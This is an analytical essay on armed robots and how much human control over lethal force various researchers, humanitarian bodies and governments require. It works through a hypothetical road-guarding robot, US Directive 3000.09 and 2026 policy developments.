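# Armed Robots Under Human Control: Whether a Person Can Keep the Decision to Kill, and Whether the Public Accepts It

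## Armed robots and the point at which a person decides

An armed robot is an uncrewed machine that carries a weapon. It may drive, fly or float. A person may steer it remotely, or its own software may do part of the work. Many governments and manufacturers give an assurance that these machines will not use lethal force unless a person decides to. The value of that assurance depends on exactly what the person decides and when, because several smaller steps lead to a shot, and software can do some of them while people do the rest.

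Under remote control, a person makes nearly all the decisions. An operator drives the robot, watches its camera feed, points the gun and pulls the trigger. With automated aiming, software points the gun. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence in weapons, describes a self-aiming rifle whose software may choose when to fire, but which will not work until a person has picked a target. With autonomous selection, the software also picks the target.

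An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects its own targets and attacks them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how such a weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors compare the surroundings with a "target profile", a stored description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon strikes when it finds a match. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already defined, as well as software that only advises people.

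The American definition is close to this one, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the shared idea the "standard view". They think it is too broad for most purposes because it includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the machine is. This is why a landmine counts as autonomous and a very sophisticated drone flown by a remote pilot does not. Control can be an issue with both kinds of machine, and the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, also covers remotely operated armed platforms.

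### One engagement, step by step

Take a tracked robot with a machine gun, parked beside a road that leads to a village. It has a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a radio link to an operator in a cellar two kilometres away. Its task is to stop enemy soldiers and vehicles from using the road. At dusk, something moves at the bend. One engagement (one use of the weapon against a target, from detection to the shot or its cancellation) then runs roughly like this:

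1. Detect: a warm shape appears on the thermal camera.
2. Identify: the operator or the software works out what the shape is. It is a truck, perhaps an army truck.
3. Track: the camera and the gun follow the truck, so that the aim stays on it.
4. Select: out of everything on the road that the gun could hit, the truck becomes the target.
5. Authorise: someone gives permission to use force against this truck, now. In some designs nobody does, and the software goes straight on.
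6. Fire.
7. Abort: someone or something calls the attack off. This can happen at any point before the first burst, and between bursts after it. Nobody can call back a bullet.

Other people would divide the sequence differently, and the official definitions name only two or three of these steps. A United Nations group of government experts has spent years in Geneva working on a definition under a treaty on particular conventional weapons. One draft described weapons that "select and engage" a target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which covers a 2025 session, whether to include "identify" as well became one of the most debated issues of the week. By December 2025 the group's draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), included all three verbs. Each added verb can narrow the definition, because a machine then has to do all three things to meet it.

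Selecting the target is the most important step. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to do this without human intervention central to the definition of an autonomous weapon. On the road, a person can still choose the target if the software only spots the warm shape and keeps the gun trained on it, but not if the software selects the truck as the target and fires.

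The steps also depend on each other, so the line is less clear than a numbered list suggests. If the software has already labelled a vehicle "enemy truck" on the operator's screen, the operator who authorises the shot may be relying on an identification that no person made.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe the person's place in this chain in terms of a loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, classified weapons by three positions a person can have relative to the loop, and these categories are still used.

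With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. The robot's software may detect the truck, identify it, track it and propose it as a target, but then it waits for the operator in the cellar to look at the picture and press a button. If the operator does nothing, the weapon does not fire.

With a human on the loop, the weapon fires on its own unless a supervising person stops it. The same operator watches the same picture, but the button now stops the weapon from firing.

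When a human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and no person can approve or stop the attack. The robot may have no radio link, or the enemy may have jammed the link. For example, an officer might switch the robot on at dusk and come back at dawn to switch it off.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers the last two arrangements. It explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene. Most of them fire at missiles, radars or warships, generally in places without civilians. A robot that picked out trucks and people on a village road would differ in both its targets and its surroundings.

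Whether a person counts as in, on or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, gives the example of a driver using cruise control that brakes and accelerates by itself. The driver is in the loop if it covers the whole business of driving the car, but on the loop, watching, if it covers only the management of speed and distance. Similarly, the officer who switched the robot on is in the loop if it covers guarding the road for the night, but out of it if it covers only the shooting of one truck. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

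An off switch causes similar confusion. *Warfare* argues that a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area does not count as supervised just because its commander can turn it off, since the gun still selects and engages targets on its own. That seems right for a gun nobody is watching, but too hasty for one with an attentive supervisor who has several seconds to use the switch as a veto. *Warfare* also classes the self-aiming rifle as "on the loop", but a person approves the engagement by choosing the target, so by the definitions above that person is "in the loop".

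Most of this problem goes away if "the loop" always means a single engagement. DiNapoli would rather drop the terms altogether, partly because they set no minimum for how well the person must be involved. An operator who approves without looking is as much "in the loop" as one who studies the picture for a minute. That complaint is fair, but the labels are still useful for one narrow purpose, recording what happens when the person does nothing.

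### Four things called human control

"Human control" is a looser phrase still, and people use it for at least four activities.

A person may control the robot remotely, driving it, aiming its gun and pulling the trigger. The operator knows only what the camera and radio link can deliver.

A person may approve each shot. For example, software finds a truck and an operator approves firing at it. The operator may be tired, rushed or wrong, but has considered that particular truck.

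A person's power to veto a robot's shot works only if that person is paying attention, has time to react and has a working link to the robot. If the link fails, a robot that needs approval stops firing, but one that only allows a veto keeps firing unless its designers have made it hold fire. The operator's speed matters as much as the link. *Warfare* notes that the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships, and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, may both allow for human control, but that people are far less able than these machines to monitor and react.

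Or a person may set limits beforehand. The officer tells the robot to cover only this 400-metre stretch, only between dusk and dawn, and to fire only at trucks of a certain shape. After that, nobody needs to look at any particular truck. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that the person who activates such a weapon does not know specifically whom or what it will strike, or precisely where or when.

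Sources disagree about whether setting limits on a weapon counts as controlling it. A joint 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treated limits on a weapon's use, including the type of target, as one of three kinds of control and held that human control needs a combination of them. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which summarises that report, says that human input at an earlier phase cannot substitute for control in use. Under the UN draft of December 2025, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Nigeria's delegation supported keeping that clarification, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's session of August and September 2026. Yet the group's report from the same session accepts that people can exercise control indirectly, through measures they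 take before the weapon is in use. Taken together, these two positions allow a government to say truthfully that a weapon is both autonomous and under human control.

Ultimate human control is stricter. It requires that a person decide on any use of lethal force and be able to stop it. Steering meets both requirements. Approving does too, as long as the operator can still cancel the shot after pressing the button, for example if a child steps into the road. A veto meets only the second requirement, because the operator could have stopped the gun but nobody decided that it should fire at a particular target. Limits set in advance meet neither requirement alone.

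The promise that a person decides can be evaded by stretching the word "decided". The ICRC maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, even when the weapon is autonomous. It takes this position to keep responsibility on people, and adds that users of these weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object triggers a strike. But a robot's seller could use the first part of that position to claim that an officer who switched the gun on at dusk "decided" on every shot until dawn. A soldier who lays a landmine has decided in the same sense. For the promise to rule anything out, the person must decide on each particular use of force against a particular target.

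### What the law of war asks of whoever decides

The person who decides also has legal duties. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

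Two of the ICRC's examples closely match the situation on the road. Enemy soldiers sometimes take over ordinary utility trucks, and a weapon set to strike such trucks carries a high risk of hitting similar ones full of fleeing civilians. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, but to a sensor he may look much like one about to fire. The ICRC concludes that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel an attack continues while it is under way. An officer who relies on preset limits would have to judge beforehand every strike the robot might make, across the whole area and throughout the night. An operator who approves each shot has an easier task, though a grainy thermal picture may still not show who is in the truck.

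The ICRC is arguing for a new treaty, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law already requires. Even that treaty would ban only some autonomous weapons, chiefly the unpredictable ones and those that target people, and would restrict the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own can therefore comply with the law of war without fulfilling the promise of ultimate human control.

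### Control and acceptance

Acceptance is separate from both. It concerns whether a public, a profession or a culture regards a use of armed robots as permissible, and people can withhold it from a machine that is lawful and works as designed. Suppose the operator in the cellar approves every shot, with time to look and a link that never drops. The villagers may still not want a machine gun on tracks beside their road, and some soldiers may think it a shameful way to fight. People may also accept a robot without real human control, for example if the operator presses "approve" every few seconds without looking but the public fears the enemy more than the robot. Tests on operators and records of real engagements can show whether people keep control. Measuring acceptance requires asking people, or observing what they refuse to buy, deploy or serve beside.

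## Levels of human supervision proposed by researchers and humanitarian bodies

Anyone who wants to test whether people keep control of an armed robot needs a standard for how much control is enough. Engineers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed several, and they disagree about which machines pass. Suppose the maker of the robot that guards the village road offers it with four settings:

- Choice: the software marks everything on the road that might be a target, and the operator picks one and fires.
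- Approval: the software picks one truck, and the robot fires only if the operator approves.
- Veto: the software picks the truck, and the robot fires ten seconds later unless the operator stops it.
- Overnight: an officer sets the stretch of road, the hours and the type of truck, and the robot then fires at whatever matches.

A human is in the loop in the choice and approval settings, on the loop in the veto setting, and out of the loop in the overnight setting.

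### Scales of automation

The oldest of the scales comes from a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, not weapons, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one, which the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

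On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the road robot is at about level 2 in the choice setting, level 5 in the approval setting, level 6 in the veto setting and level 7 or above overnight. Sheridan and Verplank were describing ways to divide work, so the scale does not rule out any level. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports after it acts, so the differences between them cannot protect the driver of a truck that the robot hits.

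Two later changes to the scale matter more for weapons. In 1978, level 6 had the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop an action, but the version Sheridan published in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens allowed only a restricted time to veto it. They also applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A robot whose software labels a truck "enemy" before the operator looks can therefore be at level 5 for firing but much higher for identification.

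Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, drew up a shorter scale for weapons. At the first level, a person finds the target, selects it and starts the attack. Levels 2 to 5 match the robot's four settings, in the same order.

Sharkey accepts level 1, accepts level 2 if the person has the time and information to deliberate, and rejects the rest. He rejects level 3, which many people would count as having a human in the loop, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator who sees a single marked truck needs a reason to say no, while one who sees four marked vehicles at least has to compare them.

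The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that Sharkey helped to found, listed conditions for human control in a 2014 statement that DiNapoli quotes. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to anything that has changed since the attack was planned. They must also take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and what else the attack might harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. On the road, an operator with a narrow thermal picture would struggle to meet the first condition on any of the four settings.

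*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It used the already common division of weapons into those with a human in, on or out of the loop. The ban would cover all weapons with a human out of the loop, as well as those with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of it.

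So the ban covers the overnight setting but not choice or approval. It is unclear whether it covers the ten-second veto, because *Losing Humanity* sets no minimum time and does not list what the supervisor must know. Human Rights Watch (2016) later used different wording, describing the weapons it opposed as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that wording, the ban might cover even the approval setting if the operator approves trucks without looking.

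### A human judgment for each attack

The term "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, as the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, acknowledges. The fullest account is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing paper for diplomats by the political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything.

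They then name four elements of control:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail safely, and an ordinary user should be able to understand it.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
3. A person acts while that information is still current, and timely intervention remains possible.
4. Someone is accountable, including the people and organisations behind the weapon as well as the commander.

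The second element is demanding for the operator in the cellar, who has to know why the army wants the road closed, what outcomes to avoid, which shapes the software identifies as an army truck, how far the bullets will travel, and who else drives that way at dusk. The approval setting meets this requirement if the operator knows all of this, but not if the operator knows only that a box on the screen has turned red.

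The unit of control is the "attack", a term from the law of war. In a companion paper, Article 36 (2016) argues that the law addresses people, since machines cannot apply legal rules. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. On this reading, a machine may not choose its own objective or go from one attack to the next without a human order.

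Article 36 does not require an operator to approve every burst, because one attack can include several shots at several objects. If the operator orders an attack on a column of three trucks, the robot may fire at all three. But if another truck appears two hours later, firing on it requires a new order, and the operator's silence during a ten-second countdown does not count as one. The veto setting therefore falls short of Article 36's standard, and the overnight setting does so more clearly.

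That conclusion depends on what counts as one attack, and Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has fixed how far apart the objects may be or how long an attack may last. An officer could call the whole night's guard "an attack", which is what they most want to prevent. If commanders could judge the legality of a large operation as a whole, they might find it lawful even though it contained many unlawful strikes. Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control, because people come and go and the commander's own aims may change. A wide stretch of open sea can still be easier to predict than a short stretch of road. Article 36 doesn't specify how large an area or how long a time is too much, so the strictness of the proposal depends on how "an attack" is defined.

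Article 36 is less strict about stopping a weapon than its reputation suggests. Roff and Moyes accept that some systems work faster than people, and in those cases would allow another system to intervene rather than a person. Article 36 adds only that a weapon operating for longer "may" need a way to be stopped. DiNapoli lists Article 36 among the bodies that require an ability to intervene, and objects that this requirement conflicts with the defensive weapons that at least 30 countries already use. The objection applies more strongly to the robot arms control committee, whose condition has no such flexibility.

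### Rules that change with the weapon and the place

Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, think the level of human control should vary with the weapon. A rule strict enough for a robot near a village would ban a gun that shoots down mortar shells, and loosening the rule to allow the gun would leave the robot with too little supervision. With every weapon, they say, a person must catch errors that the machine's own safeguards miss, be someone a court can hold responsible, and be the moral agent behind any decision to take a life.

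Their model uses a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. By default, every weapon must operate at level 1 or 2, so that a person chooses the target. States could then agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting, then a supervisor with a veto may be enough.

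Approval (level 3) could be enough if planners have already chosen the target and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed, or if the weapon is used where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a desert. Abilities that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learning, swarming or circling for hours, require closer human supervision. Level 5 is ruled out unless the area and time are so limited that each strike clearly traces back to a person.

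Civilians use the village road and trucks turn up there unplanned, so it fits neither case for approval. The robot would have to run on the choice setting unless planners had already picked out a particular truck. The veto setting is ruled out because the trucks have people in them.

The ICRC's position also varies with the weapon. In 2016, the head of its arms unit, Kathleen Lawand, was asking states to set limits on autonomy, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*. By 2021 the organisation was calling for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature, where there are no civilians, and within limits on time, area and scale. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

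An earlier ICRC list, which DiNapoli reproduces from 2017, adds that the user must know enough about the weapon, the surroundings and how the two affect each other. Under these rules, the person makes the main decision before activation and watches afterwards.

On the veto and overnight settings, the road robot breaks the ICRC's limits in three ways. It fires at soldiers as well as vehicles, its targets include utility trucks that are military only because an army is using them, and the road leads to a village. On the choice and approval settings, the robot is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, so the ordinary law of war governs it. Amoroso and Tamburrini read the ICRC more strictly. They take its ban on autonomous attacks on people to require level 1 or 2, which would also rule out the approval setting.

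### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What the person must know | What the person must decide, and when | What the person must be able to stop, and when | The road robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | No minimum; upper levels differ in what the computer reports | Levels 1–5: the action, beforehand. Level 6 and above: nothing | Level 6: the action, before it starts | Classifies all four settings, forbids none |
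| Sharkey | The situation in the target area, including changes since planning | Which target to attack, after time to deliberate | The attack, quickly, while it is under way | Accepts choice; rejects approval, veto and overnight |
| Human Rights Watch (2012) | No minimum | In the loop: a command to use force, beforehand. On the loop: nothing | On the loop: the robot's action, under real supervision | Accepts choice and approval; veto depends on the quality of supervision; rejects overnight |
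| Article 36, with Roff and Moyes | The outcome sought, the weapon and the surroundings, from current information | Whether to make this attack on this objective, before it begins | The attack, if it runs long enough for the information to go out of date | Accepts choice and approval by an informed operator; rejects veto and overnight if each new truck is a new attack |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Enough about the machine's data and reasons to judge its proposals | By default, which target, beforehand; less under agreed exceptions | Under the supervision exception: the attack, before or during it | Accepts choice; approval only for a truck chosen in planning; rejects veto and overnight |
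| ICRC | The weapon, the surroundings and how they interact | Types of target, area, duration and scale, before activation | The weapon, in time, throughout its use | Leaves choice and approval to existing law; rejects veto and overnight here |

Only the choice setting passes the test in every row. The approval setting, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, fails Sharkey's test outright and usually fails Amoroso and Tamburrini's.

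The results change if the robot is moved to a mountain pass that civilians cannot reach, is set to fire only at tanks, and has an attentive supervisor with a veto. The ICRC's limits could then allow it, provided that its behaviour is predictable and its mission short, because a tank is military by nature and the ICRC treats it as an object even though it has a crew. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban of 2012 would probably not cover it either. Sharkey would still reject it because no person chooses which tanks to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also reject it, because they class crewed vehicles with human targets and accept a veto alone as sufficient control only for weapons that defend against objects.

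The two proposals also differ on weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, a person must choose a new weapon's targets unless states agree to an exception, and they have agreed to none so far. The ICRC's treaty would allow a new weapon to operate with less control from the start, as long as it avoided the two bans and kept within the limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule gives more protection against unforeseen weapons, but it would also require countries with missile defences to negotiate permission for equipment that hardly anyone objects to.

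### Choosing each target, or setting limits

None of these proposals requires a separate decision for every bullet. Sharkey's proposal and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default come closest, because they require a person to choose each target. Both would satisfy ultimate human control as long as the operator can still stop the attack. So would Human Rights Watch's "human in the loop" category, though it includes no check on the quality of the decision. Article 36 requires a judgment for each attack, which would also mean a decision on each target if attacks stay small.

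The ICRC accepts limits set in advance for some weapons, combined with supervision. In 2015 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed a more permissive standard. According to DiNapoli, it requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon and to know enough to be sure that the use is lawful. The weapon's testing and the operators' training must also ensure effective control. Of the four definitions DiNapoli compares, this is the only one that doesn't require an ability to intervene. An officer who understood the robot and the road well enough could meet those conditions at dusk and leave the robot unsupervised overnight.

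DiNapoli holds that control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape what a system does. People can do this by designing and testing the system, operating it or overseeing it, and if they do less of one, they need to do more of another. He compares this to a father who lets his own daughter walk ahead to the edge of a road because he has taught her to stop there, but keeps a hand ready for the neighbour's child. He thinks overseeing a system does not require checking each strike. Someone directing a swarm of drones may be unable to follow every drone, but can correct the swarm after seeing what some of them did.

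This is persuasive for a gun that shoots at mortar shells, because testing can establish what a shell looks like to the sensor, and a shell cannot surrender. For a robot that attacks trucks on a road, testing can establish how often the software recognises an army truck, but not who is in a particular truck. Correcting the robot after it hits a farmer's truck protects other farmers, but not the one it hit. DiNapoli can still blame the officer if the instructions were too broad, or the developers if the software misread the truck, but this holds people accountable only after a death that nobody decided on.

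The boundary between choosing a target and setting limits is not sharp. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves as under full human control, because a person has identified the tanks and the missiles only avoid hitting the same one twice. But they object to the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn on a map. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, or the missile is wasted, but the missile picks which ones to hit.

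An early version of Brimstone worked only in this searching mode. It did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. The air force, which had no campaigner's motive, found that a search area marked on a map gave too little control for that war. This one case does not show that limits set in advance are always inadequate.

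### "Meaningful" or "mindful"

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is partly to blame for more than a dozen years of talks without a treaty. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier has exercised some control. He also finds the word too passive, because a user with a stop switch, a chain of command and a checklist could meet the standard without ever being obliged to think.

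He proposes "mindful human control", under which the operator is present, conscious and undistracted, and judges deliberately. Operators should also notice when they are tired, biased or trusting the machine too much. The robot's design can help, for example with a screen that blocks approval until the operator has checked from another source that no civilians are near the truck. After a wrongful strike, investigators could ask whether the operator had been attentive or had followed the software uncritically.

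Article 36 had answered the complaint about vagueness ten years earlier. It argued that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague, since any adjective is a placeholder until states work out which elements of control they require. DiNapoli goes further and treats the vagueness as an advantage, because practice gives such words their meaning over time. Courts have long applied the "reasonable person" standard without listing everything such a person does, and the law of war already requires commanders to take "all feasible precautions".

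*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides meaningful human control into awareness, the choice and set-up of the weapon, control of the surroundings, predictability and accountability. Under awareness, it lists reasons a controller can fail, including poor training, too much trust in the software and ignorance of the situation on the ground. Philosophers have added other conditions, and some writers would rather replace "control" with "command" than replace "meaningful" with another adjective.

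The defenders are right that changing the adjective to "mindful" would not settle the argument. Someone who favours preset limits could say that the officer was mindful at dusk. The word also leaves out half of what Roff and Moyes ask for, since even the most attentive operator cannot control a robot that behaves unpredictably. The older proposals already required the active mind that Holland Michel wants, in Roff and Moyes's second premise and in the robot arms control committee's demand for time to deliberate.

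But Holland Michel's complaint about passivity has merit. DiNapoli's definition requires the ability to understand and shape outcomes, and an operator can have that ability without using it. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the term, and suggests mindfulness as a test of whether control is meaningful. Campaigners have kept the older phrase. In Geneva in March 2026, a month before his article, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) called users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component of meaningful human control".

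## What governments require of the human operator

The United States government uses the word "appropriate" rather than "meaningful" or "mindful". Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires weapons whose design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a "human in the loop" and never uses that phrase.

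### The American directive

Besides autonomous weapons, the directive defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The class includes missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target.

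A target group must be specific, such as a certain formation of tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, nor would "army trucks of this shape", the officer's instruction to the road robot for the night. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* presents a harder hypothetical case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one or a person would have to select them again.

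The directive also does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the surroundings. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example that a defence against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time than a munition that circles over a city. The judgment can also come before the moment of firing. Officials who review a weapon look for it in the "planning and employment processes", so an officer who studies the road in the afternoon and sets the robot's limits at dusk could in principle have exercised enough judgment.

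The directive requires only operator-supervised weapons to let operators intervene and override, so the Lieber Institute overstates the rule when it says that, in practice, operators must be able to do so. For all weapons it covers, the directive calls for clear procedures to switch functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or ask for new instructions, and people must be able to deactivate AI that acts in unintended ways. These safeguards matter, but none guarantees that someone can stop a particular shot.

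### Senior review

The directive is strict mainly in its procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon goes into operational use, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. At the second stage, they also require tests under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to confuse the weapon. The weapon must go through both stages again if its software, mission, surroundings or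 targets change substantially.

Several kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they select only equipment as targets and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
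- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive does not cover mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The rule about appropriate judgment still applies under a waiver.

If an army bought four versions of the road robot, each with only one of the settings, the directive would treat them like this:

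| Setting | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because it fires at people and does not only defend against an attack |
| Overnight | Autonomous | Yes |

A robot with all four settings would also need the review, since it has autonomous modes, but the directive forbids none of them. If the officials were satisfied with the tests, training and limits, they could approve a robot that shoots at trucks all night with nobody watching.

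The directive explains how to get a fully autonomous offensive weapon approved, so it does not support Just Security's reading that the American military does not currently authorise such weapons. Just Security notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied using them, though no report suggests that it does. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have rejected any weapons, and a rejection would be the best evidence that the review works.

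### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg News saw it, and NDTV carried the story in June. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions. It then describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Completely autonomous systems may also be needed, according to the chapter, because of the speed of war and the progress of adversaries. On the village road, that would mean moving from the approval setting to the veto setting, and perhaps then to the overnight one.

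The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere, the document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for what they attack. Still, doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask industry to build.

When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe how American forces use their newer AI tools, but no rule requires it, so the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking its own policy. The directive includes a class of weapons that select and strike targets with a person only supervising, and it exempts the defensive ones from senior review. The official's statement doesn't define its terms, and it is consistent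 with those weapons only if an automatic gun that shoots down missiles is not "AI", or if its firing is not a "critical operational decision".

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor with a veto would meet that definition, and so, arguably, would an officer who reads the robot's log in the morning and changes its settings for the next night.

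A week later Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the deadline. He argued, mostly on military grounds, that a hastily fielded weapon might kill American or allied soldiers, or civilians in a country that hosts American bases, and that country might then close its bases or its airspace. He added that an enemy could try to trick the weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether anyone in the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group was working full time on preventing civilian harm.

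The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a revised directive, and the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it.

### "Ultimate human responsibility"

Congress is working on its own rule. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

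The committee specified that operators must be able to supervise the weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end its action, with a fail-safe that returns it to manual control. The weapon must keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also write the senior review into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

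An officer can take full responsibility for a truck that the robot destroyed while the officer was asleep, without having controlled the attack. But the committee's list requires more than its slogan, because a weapon that nobody can supervise or stop would fail it. The list would therefore secure the power to stop an attack, which is only half of ultimate human control. The road robot could pass on the veto setting but not on the overnight setting as the officer uses it. The list is stricter than the directive and would be harder to undo, since a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

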